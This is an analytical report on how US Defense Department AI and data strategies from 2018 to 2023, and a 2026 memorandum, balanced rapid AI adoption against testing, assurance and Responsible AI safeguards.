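# Speed of adoption versus risk and assurance in US defense AI strategies, 2018 to 2023

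## The documents, the offices and how the Pentagon tests weapons

Between 2018 and 2023, the US Department of Defense published strategies, principles and memoranda on artificial intelligence (AI) and data. In them, its leaders told the military to adopt these tools quickly and also to make them reliable, tested and ethical. To meet both demands, the department must decide when to field learning systems, which are software whose behavior engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. It can field such a system now and correct it in use, or hold it back until evidence shows that it works. Early fielding exposes real operations to the system's mistakes, while waiting leaves troops without a tool that might have helped them and perhaps leaves a rival with a better one.

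Officials use "assurance" to mean the evidence and processes that justify confidence that a system will do what it should and won't do what it shouldn't. Most people call the Department of Defense the Pentagon, after its headquarters. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War.

### Which texts bind anyone

Pentagon leaders use a strategy to announce where they want money and attention to go, but a program manager who largely ignores it breaks no rule. Directives and instructions impose duties. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, and an instruction sets out procedures. Both stay in force until someone rescinds or replaces them. A memorandum from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary falls somewhere between a strategy and a directive, since its signer can order named offices to do particular things by a particular date.

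The *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) cites Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, as an example of an existing safeguard. Under the directive, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the weapons must undergo realistic and rigorous testing. These requirements are binding but apply only to weapons, so they don't cover software that predicts engine failures, for example. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, noted in the supporting document to its *AI Principles* (2019) that officials may waive the directive's special policy review, but not the legal review, when an operational need is urgent.

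The main texts begin with the 2018 strategy and end with the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced it. In order of date:

- AI strategy, June 2018. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved a classified strategy that month, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). The Pentagon put out only an unclassified summary, on February 12, 2019, and never released the full text, so any claim about what the 2018 strategy left out is really a claim about the summary. It sets priorities. FedScoop did report one hard rule that came with it: the Pentagon's new AI center had to vet any AI project costing more than $15 million.
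- Ethical principles, February 2020. Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles for AI on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, as the Pentagon announced in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. They are department policy and cover every AI capability, in combat or in the back office. They contain no pass mark that a system has to reach.
- Data strategy, 2020. The Pentagon set seven goals for its data, among them that users can find it, trust it and share it between systems. This too was a statement of priorities, and the Chief Data Officer oversaw its execution.
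- Data memorandum, May 5, 2021. In *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks laid down five "data decrees" and ordered a series of reports and plans, with due dates between June and October of that year.
- Responsible AI memorandum, May 26, 2021. Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for putting the five principles into practice across a system's life. In *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), Hicks reaffirmed the principles and gave offices 14 days to name members of a working council and the council 150 days to finish a detailed plan. Her order bound those offices, but every deadline in it concerned a meeting, a training course, a plan or a report. None concerned a fielded system.
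- Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, 2022. This was the detailed plan, which under Hicks's timetable had been due in October 2021. It assigned 64 lines of work to Pentagon offices, by the count of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The military services and agencies had to find the people and money for their share themselves.
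- Data, analytics and AI strategy, November 2023. The Pentagon's digital and AI office issued it, as GAO records, with a foreword by Hicks. It superseded both the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. Its plainest order gave the services and agencies 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying it out. Beyond that, they were to tailor their efforts to data maturity levels that they had assessed themselves.

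The documents with deadlines were mostly orders to organize and plan, while those with the largest ambitions, for both speed and safety, were the least binding. Nobody could cite the 2018 strategy as permission to skip a required test, or its safety section as grounds to demand a new one.

The principles also arrived a year after the Pentagon published its summary. Dana Deasy, then its chief information officer, told reporters at the February 2019 launch that the early work was too urgent to wait for the principles, FedScoop reported. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the new AI center, answered that his staff considered human judgment, lawful use and accountability from the first day of any project. Both statements can be true. In effect, the Pentagon started building the organization and filled in the rules as it went. It faces the same choice with each learning system.

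### The two offices

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to speed the delivery of AI tools, spread successful ones across the military and coordinate other offices' projects. In early 2019 the center had less than $90 million and a staff on loan from the military services.

Its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), opened on February 1, 2022. Under Hicks's memorandum on the *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), it combined the JAIC with the Pentagon's data and digital-service teams and reported directly to her. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one level further from the Pentagon's top leadership.

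Each office had to deliver AI to users and also look after its safety. The JAIC's tasks in the 2018 summary range from rapid delivery to "ethics, safety, cybersecurity". The CDAO makes AI policy for the whole department, and Hicks's memorandum also authorized it to request waivers from Pentagon directives and instructions that affected its digital work. The waiver power is sensible, since the office faced decades of paperwork written for ships and aircraft. But combined with the CDAO's policy role, it gave the people with the strongest reason to want a rule waived some say over the policy that replaced it.

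### The ordinary test sequence

Most of the existing rules on evidence are part of the system for buying weapons. The Defense Innovation Board described that system in an appendix to its principles, based on Instruction 5000.02, then the main procedural text, and called the process "byzantine in application".

In outline, the acquisition process begins with a written statement of a need. The Materiel Development Decision then opens a phase, ending at Milestone A, in which officials compare ways to meet that need and plan development and testing. Engineers next build prototypes and check that the requirements are achievable, affordable and testable. Milestone B formally starts the program, and most of the design, construction and engineering tests follow. Milestone C allows limited production or deployment. A further decision opens full production, after which the system may serve for decades.

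During the middle of this sequence, the program office and its contractor conduct developmental testing to find faults and check whether the product meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions. Operational testing comes mostly later. Test organizations separate from the program office give the system to ordinary troops in conditions as close to real use as they can arrange. Some weapons also go through live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at the system or with it to learn how much damage it can withstand or cause.

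Engineers distinguish verification, the check that a product matches its specification, from validation, the check that it meets the user's need. Suppose a contract calls for software that finds 95 percent of the trucks in a set of desert photographs. A program that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if the unit that receives it operates in forest or if the unit's analysts cannot act on what the software marks. The Pentagon calls the whole process TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

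At each milestone, a senior acquisition official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a program proceeds. For major weapons programs, Congress added a check by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who does not answer to the acquisition officials. The Director must approve the plan for operational testing before testing starts. By law, the program may not move from low-rate to full-rate production until initial operational testing is complete and the Director has reported to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system proved effective and suitable. The Director cannot cancel a program, and acquisition officials may proceed even after a bad report.

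Commercial products bought off the shelf follow different rules, and in 2019 the Pentagon was already preparing a separate pathway for software, with automated tests and small, frequent releases. Much AI is more like off-the-shelf products or the software this pathway was meant for than like a fighter aircraft.

Learning systems fit the classic sequence badly because it assumes a finished product and a specification to test it against. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, assessed the state of AI testing at the board's request and identified most of the problems. A neural network holds millions of fitted numbers and no written rules, so testers cannot trace an error to a faulty line of code. Its parts are also "entangled" in ways that those of ordinary software are not. Its behavior depends on the data it learned from, and the military often cannot collect representative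 battlefield data because it does not control the battlefield. Retraining the network after testing ends in effect creates a new product. MITRE concluded that testing has to continue throughout a system's life, from data collection to maintenance in the field, which blurs the line between developmental and operational tests. Commercial firms handle similar problems partly by trying new models on live customers, but MITRE thought that this approach would expose troops to unnecessary risk.

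### Where "speed of relevance" comes from

A long sequence of checks was an obvious target for Pentagon leaders who thought they were losing ground to China and Russia. Their slogan was the "speed of relevance", which meant delivering a capability soon enough to matter against a competitor. Secretary Jim Mattis used the phrase in a speech to an Air Force audience on September 20, 2017, which Cheryl Pellerin reported in *Mattis*. He warned that if the forces failed to adapt at that speed, they would lose technical and tactical advantages they had held since the Second World War.

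Four months later the phrase became policy in the *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), the unclassified version of the plan for the whole military. The *Summary* criticizes a bureaucracy centered on "exacting thoroughness and minimizing risk above all else", then turns to a passage headed "Deliver performance at the speed of relevance". It promises to put speed of delivery first, with continuous adaptation and frequent upgrades, and to stop accepting cumbersome approval chains and "overly risk-averse thinking that impedes change". The passage concerns management in general and does not mention testing, so it does not order officials to cut tests, though an official who had absorbed it would probably not think first of adding one.

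Other leaders began using the phrase immediately. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategy official, used it to explain the strategy on the day of its release, in a news report from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018). Patrick Shanahan repeated it to the workforce in the *Deputy Secretary January Message to the Team*, adding that "we cannot afford to wait". Five months later Shanahan approved the AI strategy, and the same five words appear in the conclusion of the 2023 AI strategy.

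The 2018 AI strategy also took its description of the consequences of delay from the National Defense Strategy. The National Defense Strategy had warned that failure to meet defense objectives would bring eroding cohesion among allies, reduced access to markets and "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". The AI strategy's summary lists the same consequences, nearly word for word, as the result of "failure to adopt AI". It adds little to show that a general warning about military decline applies to this particular technology.

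People used the slogan to mean different things. Joe Dransfield, a Royal Navy officer teaching at the US Naval War College, compared its uses in *How Relevant is the Speed of Relevance?*, an essay for The Strategy Bridge. Mattis wanted an organization that delivered new capabilities faster. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is also credited with the phrase, but he wanted better information and preparation so that senior leaders had more time to weigh a decision. The Air Force applied it to buying aircraft, and the arms maker Raytheon put it in the title of a video series.

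With AI, the two senses can conflict. A tool that reaches a headquarters a year early satisfies Mattis's sense, but if its output is unreliable and staff must recheck everything, it uses up the time Dunford wanted to create. The 2023 strategy promised new products "delivered responsibly at the speed of relevance" without choosing between the two senses.

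## How the 2018 and 2023 strategies weighed speed against assurance

The 2018 and 2023 strategies call for speed and responsibility together so often that the pairing shows only that the Pentagon wanted both. The weight each demand carried is easier to judge from its place in the document's structure, the verbs used with it, and whether anyone had to meet it by a set date or against a measure.

### Five lines of effort in 2018

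The Department of Defense built its 2018 AI strategy around five lines of effort, which the public summary lists in this order: deliver AI tools for key missions; build a common foundation of data and software for experiments across the military; train a workforce; work with companies, universities and allies; and lead in military ethics and AI safety. Ethics and safety seem to be more than an afterthought despite coming last, because the summary gives them a chapter of more than a page, at least as long as the one on delivery, and gives the common foundation no chapter.

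The 2018 strategy uses more definite verbs for delivery than for ethics and safety. For delivery, the Pentagon would "launch" initiatives, "prioritize the fielding" of certain systems and incorporate AI "rapidly, iteratively, and responsibly". For ethics and safety, it would articulate principles, consult experts, fund research, pioneer new test methods and engage in dialogue. A program office could field a tool before any of this work was finished. The main safeguard already in force was the 2012 weapons directive.

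The JAIC's list of tasks follows the same pattern. Its first task was to "rapidly deliver" AI tools. Its third was to "facilitate" work that included planning, policy, ethics, safety and cybersecurity. The center was to work across the whole life of an AI application "with an emphasis on near-term execution and AI adoption". That phrase divides labor between offices, since the next lines leave longer-term research to the military laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). But the 2018 strategy described safety largely as a matter for research, so the division left much of the safety work outside the JAIC's main business.

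The 2018 summary is also much more specific about the consequences of delay than about those of failure. It has a paragraph on what would follow if the Pentagon did not adopt AI, down to the effect on export markets, but no matching paragraph on what would follow if the Pentagon adopted AI that did not work. The closest it comes is a sentence in the JAIC passage acknowledging that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error". It concludes from this that research and operations should move closer together, but does not suggest delaying adoption or describe who might be harmed.

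The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, wrote in February 2019 that the summary of the 2018 strategy presented military AI in "solely positive terms" and never precisely defined when AI was safe enough to use. The first criticism is mostly right but slightly overstated, since one sentence in the 17-page summary is about brittleness. The second is correct.

The plainest instruction about risk is in the chapter on the workforce, where the Pentagon told staff to learn by failing "quickly, early, and on a small scale" and to run experiments daily. Keeping failures small is a sensible safety condition, because a bad spare-parts forecast does less harm at one depot than at every depot. But the Pentagon did not explain how small a trial had to be, or who would decide that it had exceeded the limit. It also did not distinguish in that chapter between office software and tools that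 inform an attack.

The summary of the 2018 strategy set no deadlines for either speed or assurance. Its only figure for pace appears in praise of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military and typically awarded contracts in less than 90 days.

In March 2022, GAO reported on its assessment of the full classified 2018 strategy and its public summary. It found milestones and performance measures for some activities but not all. It also found that the strategy listed AI-related risks without explaining how the Pentagon would reduce or respond to them, and a JAIC official could not tell the auditors why. The gaps in the public summary were therefore not simply a product of declassification. However, GAO's standard covers risks to an organization's objectives, which is broader than harm from a faulty system, so the finding does not prove that the classified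 text ignored accidents.

Researchers at RAND had found a similar weakness earlier, in a Pentagon-commissioned study. They concluded that the strategy lacked the baselines and metrics needed to assess progress, according to C4ISRNET's *Report the Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI* (2019). In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) recommended that the JAIC write a five-year roadmap with both.

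The missing measures probably hurt assurance more than speed. Anyone can see whether a tool has reached a unit, but judging whether it is reliable enough requires a defined standard and evidence.

### Risk in the data strategy and the 2021 memoranda

The two-page *Executive Summary* of the Pentagon's 2020 data strategy asks leaders to treat data "as a weapon system". The strategy applies this idea to testing by committing the Chief Data Officer to work with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that testers can establish whether data tools are effective and suitable. The 2018 AI summary has nothing so specific for software outside weapons. The data strategy also made compliance with data policies a condition for "authorizations to operate", the approvals a system needs before it can run on military networks.

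The document aims to prevent a narrower range of problems. The word "risk" occurs four times in its main text. Two uses refer to human error in handling data, one is part of the title of a cybersecurity policy, and the last is "risk acceptance", meaning a decision to live with a gap in the data. Elsewhere the document covers bias, privacy and the theft of training data, and it warns once that people who interpret data without its context could reach "potentially fatal outcomes". It does not consider how a model might fail when its data are sound.

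The Department of Defense identified delay as the harm of untrustworthy data, warning that leaders who lack confidence in their data may decide late or not at all. But a commander can also trust bad data and quickly make a decision based on it.

The data memorandum of May 2021 was narrower still. Its only detailed protective measure was the fifth "decree", which required good practice in authentication, encryption and monitoring. The words "test", "safety" and "risk" do not appear. Deputy Secretary Hicks wrote, "Speeding these efforts is imperative", and directly below she listed five tasks, each with a due date, and made the Chief Data Officer responsible for reporting on them. The closest she came to assurance was to prefer tools that had "proven themselves" in operations, simulations, experiments and demonstrations. This is a reasonable filter for data platforms, but she did not name anyone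 to decide what counted as proof.

Less than four weeks after her memorandum on Responsible AI, Hicks signed the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021). It sent teams of data specialists to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, with the first due within 90 days. A team of AI experts was to follow by the end of 2021 with tools for combining sensor data, assigning aircraft and other assets, running autonomous missions and planning decisions in real time. These uses are much closer to combat than a data catalog, yet this memorandum does not mention testing, safety or risk either.

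The sequence was defensible on paper because the detailed plan for Responsible AI was due before the AI team had to deploy. But the plan slipped into 2022, and the June memorandum did not require the team to wait for it. The ethical principles and the weapons directive still applied, and the one-page memorandum did not need to repeat them. However, it set dates for the teams to arrive at the combatant commands but no date by which anyone had to show that the teams' tools worked.

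### Continuous deployment as risk management

By 2023 the Pentagon had a theory of how speed and safety fit together. It called the theory an "agile approach to adoption", after a style of commercial software development in which teams release small pieces of a product often. The 2023 strategy describes a cycle:

1. Developers build a minimum viable product, the simplest version that someone can actually use.
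2. They put it in front of users in an operational setting.
3. Users, subject experts and test specialists report what works and what doesn't.
4. Developers correct the product and release it again, and the cycle repeats.

In the strategy's example, a user asks for an advanced model to support decisions and first gets a simple dashboard, which helps the user work out better questions. The Pentagon expected this approach to produce deployment speeds "measured in hours or days, not months or years".

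Commercial engineers would recognize that target as the time it takes to push an update to software that is already running. But the target is not limited to updates. It could cover putting a new targeting aid into a command post as well as sending out a corrected version of a maintenance tool, though only the latter is ordinary good practice when done that quickly.

The strategy says the Pentagon will manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". The risks in that sentence are only the "technical vulnerabilities" that spread as the technology spreads. But the strategy also credits the same method with sustaining quality and stability, reducing bias and giving users justified confidence. Its implementation chapter makes the broader claim that each release "will incrementally reduce risk".

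Releasing updates quickly can make a learning system safer, because engineers cannot predict every way it will fail and a slow release process delays repairs as well as new features. If an enemy discovers how to fool an image classifier, troops who can get a corrected version the next day are safer than troops who must wait for next year's.

The argument depends on several unstated conditions. Users must notice errors and have time to report them. Corrections must not break something else, which is a risk whenever engineers retrain a learning system. The harm done by early versions must also be tolerable. A dashboard meets all of these conditions fairly easily. Software that marks radar tracks as hostile does not meet the last one, because an operator who fires on a wrongly marked track could kill the people on board before engineers correct the error.

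"Flawless forecasting" is also an odd description of the alternative, because test officials in the ordinary acquisition sequence ask for enough evidence to justify the next step, not a perfect prediction. The Pentagon needed to decide how much of that evidence should exist before first use, and for which kinds of system, but the strategy has no rule for either.

The 2023 strategy does contain a partial safeguard. Its chapter on goals promises clear routes to wide adoption for capabilities "deemed successful after rigorous testing". Read together with the minimum viable products, this suggests two stages, with small trials early and serious tests before mass use. That would be sensible and may well be what the Pentagon intended, but the strategy does not say who would judge success or how rigorous testing would fit into hours or days. It also lacks the 2018 strategy's explicit condition that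 failure should happen on a small scale.

The services were already working from a similar theory. A Navy official told GAO that the Navy had left risk out of its AI plans because it had not fielded enough AI to have data on risk, and that it would add risk measures as it gained experience. Experience is useful evidence, but a service that can assess risk only after fielding a system has no risk assessment to consult when it decides whether to field it.

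### The pyramid and the half page on risk

The 2023 strategy arranges its aims in a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs, with quality data at the base, "insightful analytics and metrics" in the middle and Responsible AI at the top. The middle layer covers the models and charts that leaders use to understand their own organizations. Outside the pyramid, data governance supports the lower two layers, and testing, evaluation, validation and verification support the top one. The strategy calls these test processes "imperative for Responsible AI", which is its strongest statement about testing.

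The Pentagon called the top layer of the pyramid "Responsible AI" rather than "AI", which made responsibility part of the goal instead of a check on it. The benefit is that an office that fields an unreliable tool has not reached the top. The drawback is that the definition of Responsible AI combines following the ethical principles with "delivering better, faster insights", so an office that has improved only its insights can still report progress on Responsible AI as a whole.

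The 2023 strategy's six goals cover data management, delivery of capabilities, governance and the removal of policy barriers, infrastructure, partnerships, and talent. None is about testing or assurance. Data quality, the base of the strategy's pyramid, has its own goal and an appendix of several pages with questions officials can use to assess a data set, such as how often its values match ground truth. The strategy has no such list for the processes that support the top of the pyramid.

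The 2023 strategy addresses both speed and assurance in a goal titled "Strengthen governance and remove policy barriers". Under this goal, the Department of Defense promised to revise particular policies to improve agility and the speed of deployment. On lawful and ethical behavior, it promised only to keep "upholding a steadfast commitment" it already had. The strategy also calls for "minimally prescriptive" governance, which suits an organization as varied as the Pentagon but leaves each part to decide how much evidence is enough.

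The strategy discusses risk management in about half a page near the end. It first describes the difficulty of planning resources for technology that changes quickly, and proposes giving leaders "maximum flexibility" to deliver at speed, within the rules, and using each release to lower the risk. A second paragraph covers the dangers of carrying out the strategy itself, competitors who will field their own AI, adversaries who will steal American technology, and concerns about privacy, civil liberties and bias.

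The problems this passage of the 2023 strategy describes are real, but they do not include a system failing in use and harming someone. The final sentence comes closest. It lists reliability and governability, two of the Pentagon's five ethical principles, and affirms the objectives of the Responsible AI pathway. The Pentagon promised compliance processes for privacy and civil liberties but assigned no comparable process, owner or date to failures in operation.

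The 2023 strategy was nearly as loose about speed as about assurance. It made no one responsible for achieving deployment in hours or days, and it left the CDAO and the services to agree on performance measures after publication. Craig Martell, who led the CDAO, told reporters that "iterative" guidance on implementation would follow within a few months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). He also said the strategy deliberately picked no particular weapons or tools and aimed to improve the organization that produces them. That partly excuses the lack of test standards for specific systems, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of a rule on which kinds of system need evidence before first use.

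### What the word counts show

The table compares the full public versions of the two AI strategies. The counts cover titles, headings, body text, notes and appendices, but not contents pages, repeated page headers or digital bookmarks. They include grammatical forms of the same word, so "testing" counts under "test", but not words that merely contain the same letters, such as "latest" or "safeguard".

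| Word or phrase | 2018 summary | 2023 strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| speed | 6 | 10 |
| "speed of relevance" (also counted under "speed") | 0 | 2 |
| accelerate | 8 | 9 |
| test | 4 | 5 |
| safety | 13 | 1 |
| safe | 3 | 1 |
| risk | 8 | 9 |
| responsible, responsibly | 9 | 24 |

The word "safety" appears 13 times in the 2018 strategy and once in the 2023 strategy. The fall is a little smaller than these counts suggest, because only eight of the 2018 uses are about AI safety. The others refer to the safety of citizens, the country or military equipment. But the single use in 2023 is in a description of the 2018 strategy, so the 2023 strategy never uses the word for its own plans.

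The word "responsible" became more common, appearing 24 times in the 2023 strategy, although four of those uses just mean "in charge of". Between the two strategies, the Pentagon had adopted its ethical principles and made Responsible AI the official name for applying them. Much of the increase could therefore reflect a new label for some of the same concerns.

The 2018 and 2023 strategies mostly use "speed" in different senses. Four of the six uses in 2018 describe how fast operations or office tasks would run once the military had AI. In 2023, nine of the ten uses are about how fast the Pentagon itself should adopt, deliver or reform, and the tenth is about computer processing. "Risk" appears about as often in both strategies, but half of its uses in 2018 refer to dangers to troops or civilians that AI would reduce, while none in 2023 refers expressly to troops or civilians in danger.

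The counts don't measure how binding each statement is. A binding order to test a system would matter more than any number of optimistic adjectives, and neither strategy contains a new order of this kind. The 2023 strategy is also longer, so some of its counts would be higher even if the drafters' priorities had stayed the same.

The two texts also had different audiences. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's role in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google announced that it would withdraw. The Center for Public Integrity read the 2019 summary partly as an attempt to win back academics and technology firms. Drafters with those readers in mind had a reason to write about ethics and safety at length. In 2023 the Pentagon was mainly giving instructions to its own offices. Some of the difference in vocabulary may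 reflect this change in audience, but the counts don't measure how much.

### Lost ground or separate guidance

The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* acknowledged that the 2023 strategy claims to balance speed and safety but judged that "the overwhelming emphasis is on speed". The strategy's wording supports that judgment, but it doesn't establish that the Pentagon cared less about safety than it had in 2018, because by 2023 it could have put its safety rules in other documents.

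At the launch of the 2023 strategy, Hicks told reporters that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) directed readers to two other texts, the revised weapons directive of January 2023 and a US political declaration on responsible military AI. Clark, in *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment*, reported similar remarks by Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon policy official, in January 2024. Horowitz said that the Pentagon's own policy fleshed out "in detail" the kind of governance that the declaration promoted, including appropriate testing.

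The policies in place by 2023 explain much of why that year's strategy says less about ethics and safety than the 2018 one. In 2018 the Pentagon had one directive to cite and a promise to write principles, so a chapter on ethics and safety filled a gap. Five years later it had the principles, a Responsible AI pathway and a newer directive. Repeating them would have made the strategy longer without making any system safer. The 2023 strategy refers to the pathway in a footnote and in its half page on risk.

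If the safety material had simply moved to other documents, the 2023 strategy should have told readers where to find all of it. But it never mentions the weapons directive, which the 2018 strategy described in a full paragraph and which the Pentagon had revised only months earlier. Yet one of the five outcomes it promises is "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The press release mentions the directive, but someone who read only the strategy would not know it existed.

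The 2023 strategy also claims that releasing systems repeatedly reduces risk, but it does not explain what should happen when this approach conflicts with a test requirement in another document. A program manager who wanted to field a system early could cite the strategy, while a tester who wanted to wait could cite the 2022 Responsible AI pathway, and neither document resolves the disagreement.

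Commercial AI made conflicts between speed and assurance more likely. The 2023 strategy tells offices to reuse existing government tools first, buy commercial ones second and build their own only when they must. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks acknowledged at the strategy's launch that available commercial technology might not yet be compatible with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The strategy notes that commercial products "may not meet all mission requirements" but does not tell offices what to do when a useful, available product falls short of those principles.

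Safety moved into separate guidance and became less prominent in the strategy itself. It was one of five lines of effort in 2018, but by 2023 it was a supporting process with no goal of its own. The case for speed stayed in the main text and gained a theory of risk. The effect of this shift depended on whether the separate guidance remained binding. Congress sets some of the Pentagon's test requirements, but many are the Pentagon's own rules, which it can waive. According to War on the Rocks, a defense policy journal, a new Pentagon strategy in January 2026 set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive testing requirements that are not in statute.

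## The case that delay is the greater risk

Waiving a test makes sense if waiting for its results would do more harm than fielding the system without them. Pentagon leaders and their advisers have argued since at least 2018 that this is usually the case with software.

### What a late tool costs

The 2018 National Defense Strategy warned that the Department of Defense could not expect to win "tomorrow's conflicts with yesterday's weapons or equipment", and that a backlog of postponed modernization had been growing for about fifteen years. Presenting the strategy that January, in remarks published by US Central Command, Secretary Mattis said that success goes to the country that integrates a new technology better and adapts its way of fighting sooner, not to the country that develops the technology first.

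In Mattis's version, a military that falls behind a rival might be unable to catch up by buying the same technology. After waiting two years, it can still buy the model its rival has, and probably a better one, but it will lack the two years that the rival's crews and staffs spent learning what the model is good for, collecting data from real operations and reorganizing around it. If a war starts while it is behind, a later purchase won't help.

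Delay harms troops more directly. Cameron Stanley, who became head of the CDAO in January 2026, described analysts' work before AI tools in his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress. Stanley (2026) recalled that intelligence analysts in 2017 typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies that could signal a threat. An imperfect tool should be compared with what troops have now, because a tool that misses some threats can still save lives if exhausted people miss more.

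Stanley also argued that developers learn what users need only by working beside them. He wrote that older programs kept users at a distance and too often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem. Project Maven's engineers guessed that models could search the video and alert analysts. They were right, but this wasn't enough because the analysts were still switching between eight disconnected screens. The team discovered the problem by joining the analysts at work. The early version could have passed a laboratory test of image recognition without revealing it.

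By May 2026, according to Stanley, Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He concluded that whether the technology worked was no longer in question. This is the best evidence for the speed case because it comes from a real war. But the figures measure volume and pace, and Stanley gave no rate of wrong identifications and no estimate of how many American or civilian lives were saved or lost because of the tools. He also traced Maven's success to seven years of work with users, which supports starting early more than finishing fast.

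### Cycle time as the main measure

*Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Defense Innovation Board, gives the fullest version of the engineering argument. It treats the ability to improve software continuously as central to national defense. In a January 2019 draft, the Board called speed and cycle time "the most effective metrics for software". Cycle time is roughly how long a team takes to turn a need or a discovered fault into working software in users' hands.

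The speed of software deployment is worth measuring because enemies adapt too. In its *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019), the Defense Innovation Board urged the military to deploy software at least as fast as adversaries change tactics. If an enemy changes its jamming methods every month and the Pentagon takes a year to update its radios, each update arrives about a dozen changes late, however thoroughly engineers tested it. The Board concluded in the one-page summary of its software study that existing practice "exposes warfighters to unacceptable risk".

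The Board also wrote in the study that the Pentagon still treated software like hardware and "often misunderstands the relationship between speed and security", in a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition* (2019). A long wait before production can prevent an expensive hardware recall, but the same wait can leave a known vulnerability in software unfixed.

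The Defense Innovation Board argued for speed but wanted testing done earlier and repeatedly, not skipped. Its *DIB SWAP Program Visits Questions and Observations* (2019), based on visits to Pentagon software programs, reported that testing and certification were almost always "tailgate" processes, added at the end instead of built into each release. An earlier working paper, *DIB Metrics for Software Development* (2018), put speed first but made an exception for software where safety, timing or telling targets apart was at stake. It said such software needed extensive analysis and testing before deployment, in simulation and on "iron birds", ground rigs that reproduce an aircraft's systems.

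The exception matters because cycle time does not measure whether a release works. A team can shorten its cycle by automating its tests or by dropping them. The study also covered software in general, much of it ordinary code that is easier to correct than a learning system.

### Chaillan and the ethics debates

Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, announced his resignation in September 2021. The following month he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that, in his opinion, the contest was already over. He blamed slow innovation, the reluctance of Google and other companies to work with the Pentagon, and long debates about AI ethics. He said Chinese companies had to work with their government and were investing massively without regard to ethics.

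Chaillan had run large software projects inside the Pentagon, so his account of slow innovation should be taken seriously. His point about ethics is harder to support. By October 2021 the Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles, which set no threshold for a system to meet, and the plan it had ordered for applying them was late. Neither the principles nor the plan could stop a program office from fielding a tool. Chaillan's public resignation letter had focused on other obstacles, such as a lack of money for shared infrastructure and putting officers without technical experience in charge of huge computing projects.

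His point about Google was stronger, because the Pentagon did lose a capable supplier when the company withdrew from Project Maven. But Google's employees had objected to the work itself, when the Pentagon had no AI principles to show them. It is not clear that fewer ethics debates inside the Pentagon would have changed their minds.

### What Hegseth ordered in January 2026

Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to act on this argument in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its new AI strategy. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and that officials had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means the match between a system's goals and what people intend.

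His main orders on speed were these:

- New models. The CDAO had to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers had to make this a primary criterion in future purchases.
- Waivers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute.
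- Measurement. The CDAO had to measure deployment speed and cycle time for seven "pace-setting projects" and report on them monthly. Future funding for AI tools would depend principally on how much people used them and on their effect on missions.
- Contracts. Within 180 days, officials had to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.
- Existing guidance. The CDAO had to bring all of the Pentagon's AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

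The order on existing guidance affects the earlier strategies. The 2023 strategy had left most of the safety rules to separate documents, and Hegseth told the office responsible for speed to revise any AI guidance that conflicted with his memorandum.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the 30-day provision as a requirement to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones, within a month. Hegseth's wording is slightly weaker. He ordered a delivery schedule that "enables" deployment in that time, so an official could have a model ready and still hold it back. That official would have to explain the delay, however, because Hegseth ordered monthly reports on speed but no matching report on failures.

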